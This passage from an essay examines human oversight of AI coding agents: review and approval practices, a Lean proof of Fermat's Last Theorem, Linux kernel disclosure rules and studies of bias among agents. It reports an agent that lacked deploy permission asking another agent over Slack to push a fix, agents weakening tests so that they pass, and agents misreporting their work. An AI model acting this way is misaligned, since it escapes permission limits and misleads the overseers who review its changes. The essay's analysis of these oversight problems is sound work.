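People can own an approval without giving it themselves. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* described review agents that comment on nearly every pull request but leave approval to people. Manji cites this as a description of how Anthropic works. The description is true of that product, but Clinton also describes automated approvals. Anthropic sorts its code by risk and requires human approval for some entire codebases. Elsewhere, software can approve changes, and people review a sample of its decisions, weighted towards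 the riskier ones. In November, Anthropic began offering customers a similar service. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Claude Ship* (2026) describes agents that approve pull requests under policies a team sets. Kobie's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* (2026) quotes the company's warning that the service may "miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues".

Sampling takes far less time than reviewing every change, but it mainly measures how reliable a company's automated approvals are. If one change in a thousand had a serious fault, 30,000 merges a day would include 30 faulty ones. Reading a random 1 per cent would take 50 hours a day and find a faulty change about once every three days. Weighting the sample by risk should find more, provided the risk scores are good, but many faulty changes will still be in use before anyone reads one.

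Clinton gives two figures in support of automated review. The share of pull requests that receive substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 per cent, but this doesn't show that fewer bugs get through. The more informative figure is Anthropic's estimate that its current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs had escaped whatever review existed at the time, so catching a third is a real gain, but the other two-thirds would probably have escaped again.

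Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026) say in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that the team explicitly aims for the least human review time that doesn't increase reverts (merges that somebody later undoes) or incidents. This is a sensible way to find out which reviews were wasted, but both measures include only the faults that people notice, so the clinic's new logout time would have looked like a success for three weeks.

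Anthropic has also moved its automated testing to after the merge and before deployment, according to Manji. A merge there is no longer evidence that the tests passed, so Manji recommends that companies that move their tests also collect their evidence at the new point. The later a test catches a faulty change, the more other work may already depend on it. Review agents and security scans still run when a pull request is opened.

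### Thirteen million lines that nobody has to read

There is one kind of program that people can reasonably accept without reading most of it. Fermat's Last Theorem is about the equation

aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no whole numbers above zero solve aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete proof that a computer can check. Its agents wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which software verifies every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the work took 11 days and produced 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 18 years of full-time work to read the code.

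Dozens of agents did this under one researcher, Tianyi Peng. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) explains that early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. Peng then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform he had designed with colleagues at Columbia University. It keeps a graph linking each statement to the smaller statements that would prove it. An agent could split a hard statement into parts, or query the graph for unproved parts that were ready to work on. Each statement had its own file, so agents rarely interfered with one another's work.

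Zhang and colleagues later had 1,000 agents repeat the proof without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. One agent led and 999 helped, using a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes. They finished in 28.7 hours, with a proof one-seventh as long as the first. However, they started with 60 statements to prove, the definitions those statements used, and 47 smaller results from the first proof. They also ran on a newer model. The shorter time therefore doesn't measure what the extra agents contributed. The run does show that a very large team can work without supervision when people have already specified the result exactly.

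If Lean accepts the proof, the theorem follows from its assumptions, whoever or whatever wrote the steps. A person still has to trust the checker and confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the theorem, that its definitions are right, and that the proof uses only accepted axioms and leaves no step unproved. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is especially easy to check because it needs only whole numbers, addition and powers. An agent might have misdefined an advanced concept partway through the proof, but Lean would still accept the final step only if it followed from what the agents had actually proved.

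The statement itself needs careful reading. Suppose someone had mistakenly required n to be greater than 2 and less than 3. No whole number fits, so the theorem would cover no cases, and Lean would accept a very short proof.

Ordinary software rarely has a specification this complete. Even sorting a list is easy to specify badly. A rule that the output must be in order permits a program that always returns an empty list, unless another rule requires it to keep every item. At the clinic, a checker could have proved that the site logs everyone out after exactly 60 idle minutes, but the proof, though correct, wouldn't have helped. Clinton describes tests at Anthropic for rules such as "user A can never read user B's data". The clinic's site might have passed that test, because the person at the front desk was still logged in as the receptionist.

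### Reading for faults and reading to understand

Some developers argue that enough tests can do for ordinary software roughly what Lean does for a proof. On 23 July 2026, Robert C. Martin, who wrote the programming guide *Clean Code*, posted that he had stopped reading any of the code his agents wrote, because that was the only way to benefit from their speed. Instead, he surrounded the agents with "extreme constraints", including tests of small pieces of code, tests written as everyday scenarios, and mutation testing, which breaks a program on purpose to check whether its tests fail. He said this gave him very high confidence in the result. Seemann (2026), in *Releasing AI-generated software*, quotes the post and notes that Martin has since retreated from this way of working. His retreat doesn't refute the argument, which other people still make.

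Mark Seemann's first reaction was to ask how anyone who doesn't read the code can know that it is correct. He then reconsidered, because reading never guaranteed correctness either. He thinks belief in a program is justified when people have made predictions about it that could have turned out false, and tested them quickly. On this view, a test is useful only if it would have failed had the code been wrong. Seemann says the most common mistake in test-driven development is omitting a test because nobody thought to write it, and a developer may not realise it is missing. He sees no inherent barrier to software whose code no person reads. He thinks such software needs to be better than what people produce, not perfect, though he doesn't say it has reached that standard.

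Combining constraints works better when they miss different faults. Suppose 1,500 of 30,000 changes are faulty and a set of tests catches 90 per cent of them, leaving 150. If a second set also catches 90 per cent, and its misses are unrelated to the first set's, 15 remain. If both sets come from the same misreading of the request, all 150 may remain, even though the developer will feel much safer. Martin's list of constraints is strongest against careless coding, where different tools fail in different ways, and weakest against a wrong idea of what the program should do.

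Osmani (2026), in *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates*, warns that an agent may also weaken the tests by changing what they check instead of fixing the code. He gives the example of an agent that adds a new way to log in and drops an existing one because the screen has room for only three. The tests pass, but customers lose a login option they wanted. Osmani still thinks it is unrealistic for people to read everything, and suggests they concentrate on the riskiest parts.

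Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, objects that nobody can be responsible for what they don't understand. Most of the cost of software comes from keeping it running after it is written, and people need to understand it to repair it when the AI fails. Ewerlöf doesn't demand that people read everything, and he exempts software for personal use, prototypes, throwaway automation and cyberweapons, whose makers want to cause harm. For other software, he thinks the effort should depend on how many people a failure would affect, how far it could spread and how soon anyone would notice.

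Osmani, who is much more enthusiastic about agents than Ewerlöf, provides some of the best evidence for Ewerlöf's argument. He merged a feature for marking favourite films after its tests passed and it seemed to work in his browser. A few days later, he wanted to change what happened when a user tapped the icon, but found he couldn't explain how the feature worked. Although he had approved the change and owned the repository, he had to go through the code step by step before he could direct the agent properly.

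The Claude Code team takes a more relaxed view. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody has a complete mental picture of its code, about 90 per cent of which Claude now writes. Nobody has a complete picture of most large programs that people wrote either, but somebody had usually understood each part at least once. When agents write the code, there may be parts that nobody has ever understood.

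Morris, who wants people to improve the instructions and checks instead of correcting each result, offers a partial answer. He argues that agents work faster and get stuck less often in well-organised code, so a company has a practical reason to keep its code orderly even if people seldom look at it. Clinton says that when an agent at Anthropic discovers a new kind of bug, the company updates the instructions agents read before they write code. But somebody has to find the first example, often by reading code or hearing from an unhappy user.

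These writers mostly agree that people should stay accountable and that risky code deserves more attention, but they differ over what reading is for. Martin uses tests instead of reading to find faults, and for that purpose the case against reading every line is good. Ewerlöf worries that tests don't give anyone enough understanding to explain the program. In practice, then, they disagree about whether people can acquire that understanding when they need it. Agents at Anthropic already read the logs after a failure, trace the cause and write the report. If people can rely on those explanations, Ewerlöf's argument is much weaker. However, agents often misreport their own work, and discovering during an outage that an explanation is wrong would delay the recovery. A fair comparison would give the same failure to two teams, one that had read its code and one that hadn't, and measure how long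 each took to recover.

Courts may assign responsibility before this argument is settled. Seemann imagines a developer blaming the model in court, and the judge replying that she can't send an LLM to prison but can sentence the person who signed off the release. He compares this with Denmark's approval of Tesla's driver-assistance system, which leaves the driver responsible, and expects people to take the risk anyway. The essay *the final bottleneck* considers whether responsibility could move to the organisation, as it did in the textile industry when responsibility for bad cloth passed from the weaver to the factory. That would be fairer to a developer who could not have read the code. The Claude Code team's rule, "You land it, you own it", keeps responsibility with the individual who merges a change. The rule is fair if that person may refuse to merge what they don't understand, but much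 less fair if their employer expects them to merge hundreds of changes a week.

### When agents ask permission first

Reviewers read code after an agent has written it, but permission requests let a person stop an action before it happens. How much people use that power seems to change as they get used to an agent. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the number of actions Claude Code took between human inputs rose from about 10 to about 20 in the six months to August 2025. One engineer compared the change to using Google Maps, at first only on unfamiliar routes and eventually on the daily commute. Yet more than half of the 132 staff surveyed said they could fully delegate at most 20 per cent of their work.

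The number of actions is an indirect measure of trust. It doesn't show how many requests people refused, and better models or different tasks could also have lengthened the runs.

Frequent requests can turn approval into a reflex. A developer might get 80 permission requests a day from an agent, nearly all to run a test or open a file. Reading them properly would take 20 minutes a day, at 15 seconds each, and the answer would almost always be yes. The developer learns to expect harmless requests and starts approving them as soon as the box appears. If the eightieth request is to delete a table of patients' bookings, it appears in the same box, and the developer may approve it without reading it. The developer may then get the blame, even though the habit formed because so many harmless requests needed approval.

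If the tool asks only about risky actions, the developer might see two requests that day and have time to think about both. An approval would also be better evidence that somebody had made a decision. But someone, or some software, must decide beforehand what counts as risky. That is easy for deleting a storage volume, as the agent did at PocketOS, if the filter covers commands sent to outside companies, but hard for changing a 15 to a 60 in a settings file. The developer also no longer gets a stream of small requests showing what the agent is doing, and if the filter lets an action through, whoever set up the filter is the person who can explain that decision.

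A filter that checks one agent at a time can miss what several do together. Clinton describes an agent at Anthropic that investigated incidents but had no permission to deploy a fix. After a model upgrade, it contacted another Claude agent over Slack, unprompted, and asked it to push the fix. A human review gate stopped the change. Clinton concluded that a company should limit what agents can access and do, including through other agents, rather than rely on the instructions it gives them.

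No person could have answered requests from 1,000 agents anyway. In the second Fermat run, software checked every command and file edit before it took effect, and each agent worked in an isolated environment without internet access. A mistake there could waste computing time but could hardly delete a customer's data. A company can't isolate an agent as completely if the agent has to repair a live booking system, so a person's approval is still most useful for that kind of work.

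## Open-source rules and the cost of review

Anthropic controls how many changes its agents submit, but an open-source project doesn't have that control because anyone can send it code. Its maintainers, many of them volunteers, must decide which submissions deserve their time. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, now has written rules for contributors who use agents. These contributors email their changes, called patches, to the maintainers of the relevant part of the kernel.

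### What a signature certifies

Every Linux kernel patch needs a "Signed-off-by" line with a person's name. Whoever adds the line accepts the Developer Certificate of Origin, which states that they wrote the patch or otherwise have the right to submit it under an open-source licence. According to the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, agents must not add this line, because only humans can legally certify the statement. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, check that it complies with the kernel's licence and take full responsibility for it. An agent that finds a bug must leave its report for a person to review and must not send anything itself.

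The signature gives maintainers a person who has publicly accepted responsibility. They can question that person about the patch and refuse their later patches, which covers most of what Bovens means by accountability. But the signature doesn't show that the person read the code. It is a line of text that git can add automatically, and an agent on someone's computer could add it in that person's name, much as Manji's sessions submitted approvals under his name. The certificate also concerns the right to submit code, not its quality, so someone can sign it truthfully and still be wrong about what the patch does.

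QEMU, an open-source program that imitates computer hardware, uses the same certificate, but in 2025 it adopted a policy of declining any contribution that its maintainers believe includes AI-generated content. The stated reason is that contributors can't certify the licence status of a model's output while the law on it is unsettled. This is a consistent reading of the certificate, and it gives QEMU some protection if a model turns out to have copied someone's code. The policy also turns away good work and relies on contributors to admit what they used. Linux accepts AI-generated code and leaves the signer to answer for its origin, much as Cursor's terms leave users to bear the risks of its suggestions. But a volunteer can't easily check whether a model has reproduced somebody else's program.

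### The disclosure tag that Linux dropped

At a summit in late 2025, Linux kernel maintainers agreed that contributors should disclose their tools and that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Under the rule that followed, contributors were asked to add an "Assisted-by" tag naming the agent and the model. In July 2026, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that naming models gave their makers free advertising and gave reviewers little information. The shorter tag went into the kernel documentation. When Corbet (2026) asked colleagues whether they supported the change, he mentioned that at least one maintainer was already deleting the tags before accepting patches.

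Maintainers disagreed about how useful the tag was. Greg Kroah-Hartman wanted to know when a contributor had used an LLM so that he could review the patch accordingly. Hildenbrand (2026) wrote that he couldn't learn from the tag how a contributor had used the LLM, and that he could conclude nothing from a missing tag. Another developer asked how much help required a tag, since one person might generate a whole patch from a single prompt and another might review a generated patch carefully. Konstantin Ryabitsev had an agent add details such as "design, codegen, tests", which would give a reviewer more information but still depends on honesty. In a thread that Stoakes (2026) joined, Vlastimil Babka pointed out that nobody could enforce the rule, because people can deny having used AI.

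Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that by October about 10 per cent of the 18,533 commits in Linux 7.3 carried the tag, though developers believed that AI use was much more common. Sasha Levin, who had pushed for the original agreement, proposed dropping the requirement, and Kroah-Hartman now agreed. Laurent Pinchart argued that clear expectations about AI are necessary even if some people ignore them. In reply, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, rejected the whole idea of restricting particular tools and said that developers need to understand what they are doing, whatever they use. Pinchart has a point, because honest contributors can still learn from an unenforceable rule what reviewers want to know. But a reviewer who took a missing tag to mean that a person had written the code would often have been wrong.

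The current rules no longer mention the tag. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* still asks contributors to say which tools they used, and to include their prompts if a few prompts produced most of the code. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) quotes a report by the news site LWN that maintainers want this information in the cover letter (the email that introduces a set of patches) and don't need it in the changelog stored with each change. LPAR objects that it will then be hard to tell whether AI-generated code caused a defect. Investigators could still look through the public emails, but a tag in the changelog would let them search the whole history with one command.

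### Rules in other projects

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hora and Robbes looked for AI policies in the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories and found them in 118. Of those 118 policies, 78 per cent permitted AI assistance, 51 per cent required disclosure and 74 per cent required human involvement. This is the best available count, and it doesn't support the claim in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted AI-generated contributions.

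At most about 26 of the 1,000 projects had a ban, and about 60 required disclosure. In 882 projects, a newcomer who had used an agent would have had to ask the maintainers what they wanted or guess.

### What 239 reviewers said they would accept

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, about half of whom had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. The researchers described eight kinds of change that had passed all automated checks and asked how likely respondents were to accept each without further explanation, first if a human had written it and then if an AI had. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

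| Kind of change | Human author | AI author |
|---|---|---|
| Minor cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Extra tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Reorganising code without changing what it does | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Improving performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code that handles several tasks at once | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new feature | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

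The gap is widest for reorganised code, because the contributor claims that the code's behaviour won't change, and ordinary tests may not reveal it if it does. Renaming "client" to "patient" in 60 of the clinic's files would be an example.

These answers probably exaggerate the effect of AI authorship. The AI question always came after the human one and mentioned additional human explanation, so Rahman and colleagues treat the differences as upper limits. Respondents also judged descriptions rather than code. The sample may over-represent people with strong opinions, because the researchers received only 261 responses after collecting nearly 3,900 email addresses and advertising on LinkedIn.

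Few respondents rejected AI-generated work outright. Before reviewing it, 66.5 per cent wanted the tests to pass, 56.9 per cent wanted a clear description, and 41.8 per cent looked for evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Only 19.2 per cent said they applied the same criteria to every author. The most common reason for postponing or skipping a review was a vague or generic AI-generated description, which 64.9 per cent chose. These demands are partly a response to workload, as 77.8 per cent said they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common.

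### Reviewability debt

One respondent complained about changes that save the author ten minutes but take an hour of the reviewer's time. Rahman and colleagues call this transferred work reviewability debt. It arises when a pull request looks finished but its contributor hasn't explained its purpose, kept it to a sensible size, tested it properly or settled who will maintain it.

Suppose Ana, a student who has never contributed to open source, notices that a free calendar program shows some appointments an hour late after the clocks change. She asks an agent to fix this and submits the result ten minutes later. The pull request changes 400 lines in 12 files, passes every check and has a fluent description that would suit almost any bug fix. The maintainer spends an hour working out why the fix needed 12 files, whether it moves appointments that people have already saved, and what happens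 in countries that don't change their clocks. If Ana had spent half an hour on these questions and written down the answers, the maintainer might have needed only 15 minutes. The whole job would have taken 55 minutes instead of 70, and Ana would have done most of it.

"Debt" is a slightly misleading name, because Ana can walk away without repaying anything, whereas programmers who leave their own code in a mess often have to work with it later. Newcomers left work for reviewers long before agents existed, but reviewers often put up with it as a way of teaching people who had clearly made an effort and might stay. Of the 128 usable answers about how a contributor's effort affects reviewers, 57 per cent described giving more time and explanation to people who had visibly put in work. Agents make it much harder to see who has put in that work.

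The kernel's rules are meant to move some of this work back to the contributor. An agent that finds a serious-looking bug must try to reproduce it, write a fix, test the fix and say plainly what it couldn't do. The documentation explains that maintainers "waste too much time analyzing unverified reports and untested fixes". Despite these rules, in November 2026 Lorenzo Stoakes, a long-standing reviewer of the kernel's memory-management code, gave up reviewing outside the areas he maintains. TechPowerUp's *Long-Time Linux Kernel Maintainer Inundated With AI-Generated Submissions Steps Down* quotes his explanation that the volume of AI-generated patches had left him without the "bandwidth". Contributors in those other areas, including any who never used an agent, have lost an experienced reviewer.

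The pressure may ease. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reports that Torvalds thinks the worst may be over. AI can also do some of the reviewing, and Posch says kernel developers secured a budget to run several leading models on each patch. But a maintainer can't learn from an AI review whether Ana will still be around when her fix breaks something.

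### A newcomer's pull request and four kinds of fairness

German and colleagues distinguish four kinds of fairness in code review, which concern the outcome, the procedure, personal treatment and information. A maintainer could treat Ana unfairly in any of these ways, even if her code is bad.

It is fair for the maintainer to reject Ana's pull request if the fix is wrong or would take more time to check than the bug is worth. It is unfair if a regular contributor's equally unclear patch would have had a second chance. Whether and when the maintainer looks at the request is also part of the outcome. In the survey, 13.4 per cent of respondents said they now review AI-authored pull requests last, so in a project with a permanent queue, Ana's might never be reviewed, however well she had prepared.

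A fair procedure applies the same requirements to similar changes. The project could reasonably require anyone who changes how the calendar stores times to include a test with saved appointments. Of the respondents, 33.1 per cent said they applied a stricter standard to newcomers they suspected of submitting one-off AI-assisted work than to established contributors, which is harder to justify. An established contributor's agent can make the same mistakes, although that contributor is more likely to be there to fix them. Suspicion is also an unreliable basis for a rule, because someone who wrote every line by hand may sound like a chatbot.

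A reviewer who thinks of the author as a machine can easily overlook how they treat people. One respondent wrote, "AI reviews are purely transactional. I can be totally blunt". But Ana may well read the comments herself, and she may have no way of knowing that the reviewer would have been kinder to somebody who hadn't used an agent.

Telling contributors what a submission lacks may be the easiest way to treat them fairly. The maintainer could stop reading after two minutes, ask what happens to saved appointments, and invite Ana to reopen the pull request with a test. That takes far less time than a full review and gives her something to act on, whereas Peralta and colleagues found that a third of rejections had no visible reason. Rahman and colleagues argue that fair treatment means a clear way back into review, not identical handling of every submission. This seems right, because requiring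 an hour for every submission would be unfair to the maintainer too.

Their survey suggests that this way back is open to people without a reputation. When respondents judged newcomers' AI-authored pull requests, 82.4 per cent gave a lot of weight to a professional response to feedback, and only 23.4 per cent to an active GitHub profile. Rahman and colleagues reason that it is hard to respond well without understanding the change, but that may not stay true for long. Ana could paste the maintainer's questions into the agent and send back its answers. They might be correct, but the maintainer would learn little from them about what she understood.

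### Why one-time contributors succeed less often

Newcomers may already be less likely to have their contributions merged. According to Rahman and colleagues, Afroz and colleagues studied 294 repositories and estimated that the merge rate of one-time contributors had fallen 18.18 per cent below the level otherwise expected. If the expected rate was 50 per cent, for example, the actual rate would be about 41 per cent.

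AI could have caused this by lowering the quality of submissions, or simply by increasing their number. Suppose a project would have received 100 pull requests from one-time contributors and merged 50. If agents raise the number of submissions to 122 and the project still merges 50, its merge rate falls by 18 per cent, even though it accepts as much outside work as before. A more troubling possibility is that reviewers have become wary of all newcomers, including those who don't use AI. The survey makes this plausible, since reviewers often have to guess who has used AI.

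Some of the fall may have nothing to do with AI. The estimate depends on a prediction of what would have happened otherwise, so other changes in the same period, such as a shortage of maintainers, could also have contributed to the difference. The group of one-time contributors can also change, because a newcomer whose first pull request succeeds may come back and no longer belong to it. If projects became better at keeping successful newcomers, the merge rate of one-time contributors would fall, even though newcomers as a whole were doing better.

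A stronger test would follow every newcomer's first pull request, whether or not they returned, and compare projects that received many AI-generated submissions with similar projects that received few. Afroz and colleagues also interviewed and surveyed practitioners and report growing pressure from contributions. AI therefore probably caused part of the fall, but the 18.18 per cent figure doesn't measure its effect.

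Projects could turn many of these people away and notice little difference at first. Rahman and colleagues cite research by Pinto and colleagues, who found that casual contributors made up 49 per cent of contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote under 2 per cent of the commits. The loss would come later, if some of the people turned away would otherwise have become maintainers. When Steinmacher and colleagues surveyed people whose pull requests had failed, about 30 per cent said the experience had demotivated them or discouraged them from contributing again.

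### What disclosure costs the person who discloses

If Ana said that an agent wrote the fix, the maintainer would know to look for changes that Ana hadn't examined herself. Disclosure also helps people who later investigate a defect, and it may matter legally. LPAR points out that anyone who registers a copyright in the United States must identify the AI-generated parts of a work, and argues that hidden AI use will make the kernel's licence unenforceable there. That claim goes too far, since the kernel contains decades of code that people wrote, but a project may one day need to show which parts of its code people wrote.

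If Ana discloses that she used AI, other engineers may also think she is less competent. In an experiment that Oguz Acar and colleagues described in *Harvard Business Review* in 2025, 1,026 engineers at a technology company evaluated the same piece of code. Those who were told that its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9 per cent lower on average. The gap was 13 per cent when they believed the author was a woman and 6 per cent when they believed the author was a man.

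This is better evidence of a penalty than Rahman and colleagues' scenarios, because the code was identical and only the description of its author changed. Part of the penalty may be reasonable, since good code is weaker evidence of its author's skill if a model wrote some of it. But that doesn't explain why the penalty was twice as large for women as for men. The experiment measured opinions of a colleague, not decisions to merge a stranger's patch, so it can't show how often disclosure prevents a merge. Gender may affect merge decisions too, since Rahman and colleagues cite research by Terrell and colleagues in which acceptance patterns on GitHub varied with whether a contributor's gender was identifiable.

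A disclosure rule that can't be enforced penalizes the contributors who follow it. Draft wording that kernel developers discussed in January 2026 told contributors to expect extra scrutiny in proportion to how much of a patch their tools had generated. This makes sense as a way to review code, but contributors can avoid the scrutiny by hiding their use of AI, while those who admit it wait longer and face more questions. The kernel's guidelines also cover changelogs translated from another language, so a contributor who needed help only with English could come under the same suspicion as one who generated the whole patch.

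A bare "Assisted-by: LLM" tag seems the worst form of disclosure for newcomers, since it exposes them to the penalty and gives the reviewer almost no useful information. Rahman and colleagues also consider disclosure alone too weak, and want contributors to record what the AI generated, what a person revised, which tests they ran and who will maintain the result. That would be too much for a spelling correction, but a project could ask for it on risky changes. It could also ask all contributors what they checked, whether or not they used AI, so that an honest answer wouldn't single anyone out.

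Ana might write that an agent produced the fix, that her own saved appointments didn't move, and that she hadn't tested it in other time zones. The maintainer might think a little less of her as a programmer, but would know where to start the review.

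## Experiments on bias in groups of agents

Ana's reviewers were people, who might think less of her for using an agent. Agents can also treat people unequally, both in the code they write and in the reviews they give, and talking to one another may make this better or worse. Yang-Smith and colleagues searched for research on the subject in November 2025. They started with 350 records and kept 18 studies, which used three different notions of fairness:

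| Notion of fairness | Studies | What the studies usually measured |
|---|---|---|
| Less bias against social groups | 9 | Scores on bias tests, or gaps between groups |
| Trustworthy governance | 5 | Nothing, because most argued from principles |
| Fair dynamics among agents | 4 | How agents influence one another |

The review sorts the measures into four kinds: benchmark scores, differences between social groups, agents' behaviour towards one another, and conceptual arguments without numbers. Ronanki's responsibility matrix falls under governance, and Yazdanpanah's account of group blame falls under dynamics among agents.

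These results can't be compared on a common scale because a system can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose the clinic tries out three teams of agents to decide which patients to phone about free appointments. In the first team, two agents always copy the third, which happens to treat all patients alike, so the team is extremely conformist but its results are fair. In the second, the agents think independently but each leaves out patients over 70, so the team is very biased without any conformity. The third has a named person accountable for every decision, but could still be conformist or biased.

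Yang-Smith and colleagues add that studies of social bias rarely measure how agents interact, although their own table lists such a measure for three of the nine studies. Even studies with the same notion of fairness use different models, numbers of agents and rules of conversation.

### Dividing tasks between men and women

In *Towards Implicit Bias Detection and Mitigation in Multi-Agent LLM Interactions*, Borah and Mihalcea (2024) had agents divide work in 111 scenarios. In one, Rachel, Alex, James and Lily run a school computer lab, where two tasks are technical and two are clerical. Each agent plays one character and knows only the characters' names and genders. It proposes a division of the tasks before seeing the others' proposals, discusses the proposals for two rounds, and then gives its final answer.

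A division is stereotypical if it mostly follows gender stereotypes, anti-stereotypical if it mostly reverses them, and neutral if it balances the tasks. The bias score is

(stereotypical divisions − anti-stereotypical divisions) ÷ all divisions

If the four people in the lab each got one task at random, both technical tasks would go to the men in one division out of six and to the women in another one out of six, so the score would average zero. The actual scores were much higher:

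| Model | One model, no group | Agents' first proposals | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Agents were more biased after discussion than in their own first proposals, which supports Borah and Mihalcea's conclusion that discussion increases bias. But most of the bias was already in the first proposals, and the group of GPT-4 agents ended up less biased than GPT-4 working alone. The results in the table therefore give a company no clear reason to prefer one agent to several.

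In another version, the researchers privately told every agent to claim the same task. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score then rose from 0.27 to 0.57. Much of that rise probably came from agents giving up that goal, since they ended with the same result as when they had no goal.

The bias could be changed. With extra training and a prompt to check its own answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.01 on new scenarios. GPT-4, which got only the prompt, overcorrected and favoured anti-stereotypical divisions.

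### Majorities and larger models

In *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran 2,600 debates on five political topics, such as basic income. Debaters from the GPT, Claude and Qwen model families tried to persuade a neutral agent, GPT-4o, which chose whom to support after each of three turns.

When two debaters faced one and all used equally large models, the neutral agent sided with the pair in 58 to 72 per cent of turns. The paper calls this conformity, but it is weak evidence that the neutral agent sided with the pair because it was the majority. The paper describes the neutral agent as choosing the most persuasive debater, and a random choice among the three would favour the pair 67 per cent of the time. Two debaters can also offer more arguments than one.

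The effect of model size is more convincing. A larger model facing two smaller ones won 66 per cent of turns when it argued for the proposal and 58 per cent when it argued against. Choosing a debater at random would have given it 33 per cent. A strong reviewing agent might similarly outweigh two weak ones, which helps only when the strong one is right.

### How stereotypes spread between agents

*The Social Cost of Intelligence* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested groups of four agents on multiple-choice questions from three bias tests. The correct answer was always some version of "unknown", and the other two answers relied on a stereotype. The researchers varied whether the agents spoke for particular social groups and whether they cooperated, debated or competed. The table shows how often a run on one of the tests, BBQ, ended without any agent giving a stereotyped answer.

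| Setting | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, no social group | 93.1% | 66.0% | 47.8% |
| Four cooperating agents, no social group | 93.1% | 59.6% | 39.4% |
| Four competing agents, no social group | 86.5% | 53.2% | 38.6% |
| Four competing agents from conflicting groups | 26.7% | 17.7% | 18.0% |

The paper's most striking claim, that communication can more than triple the number of agents giving stereotyped answers, comes from a test of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, in which conflicting groups competed. Few companies would assign their coding agents to rival ethnic groups and tell them to defeat one another. Cooperating agents with no social group are the closest match to a software team, and in that setting GPT-4.1 mini did as well in a group as alone. The two weaker models did worse in groups, but this doesn't prove that communication made each agent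 more biased, because a group failed if any one of its four agents gave a stereotyped answer.

Stereotypes appeared and spread mostly in the first round of conversation, and later rounds rarely removed them. They were less common when the agents had fewer connections. With five GPT-4o mini agents from conflicting groups, 86.9 per cent of runs stayed free of stereotypes when the agents formed a chain, against 81.8 per cent when every agent saw all the answers. A pipeline that passes work from planner to coder to tester resembles the chain. But limiting what agents see can also cause problems, as it did when the reviewer in the case of the clinic's missing email compared the code only with the plan.

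### Hiding who gave an answer

An agent may also judge an answer by its source. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested this with five open models on knowledge and reasoning questions, including medical exams and school mathematics. "Identity" here means only whether an answer is labelled as the agent's own or another agent's.

They model a disagreement between two answers as a contest of weights. Let *a* be the agent's existing belief in its own answer and *b* its belief in the other agent's. Seeing the answers again with their labels adds *s* to its own and *p* to the other agent's. The chance of switching is then

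(b + p) ÷ (a + b + s + p)

An agent that slightly prefers its own answer (*a* = 3, *b* = 2) but defers to others (*s* = 1, *p* = 4) would switch 60 per cent of the time. If the researchers remove the labels, the agent can't tell who gave which answer, so *s* and *p* must be equal. With both at 1, it would switch 43 per cent of the time.

The measured effect was sometimes larger. With labels, Qwen 2.5 32B switched to the other agent's answer in 80 per cent of disagreements on medical questions and kept its own in 19 per cent. Without labels, the figures were 51 and 49 per cent, close to the even split one would expect from two copies of the same model with no reason to favour either. The labels made agents more deferential in 18 of 20 combinations of model and test.

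Deference can help, since the other agent may be right. In the same medical test, hiding the labels made agents 64 per cent less likely to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one, but also 15 per cent less likely to correct a wrong answer. That looks like a good trade. A company could hide the labels from the agents but keep them in its logs, so that people can trace who proposed what.

Developers who hide some information from agents should be careful about what else they hide. *Silent Dissent* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents faced peers who disagreed with them. Qwen3.5-4B gave in 8 per cent of the time when it could see its own earlier answer, and 89 per cent of the time when the researchers hid that answer. In three of the four models tested, the internal activity of agents that gave in still contained a step of their original reasoning. Agreement among agents may therefore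 mean only that some of them stopped objecting.

### Whether newer models behave the same way

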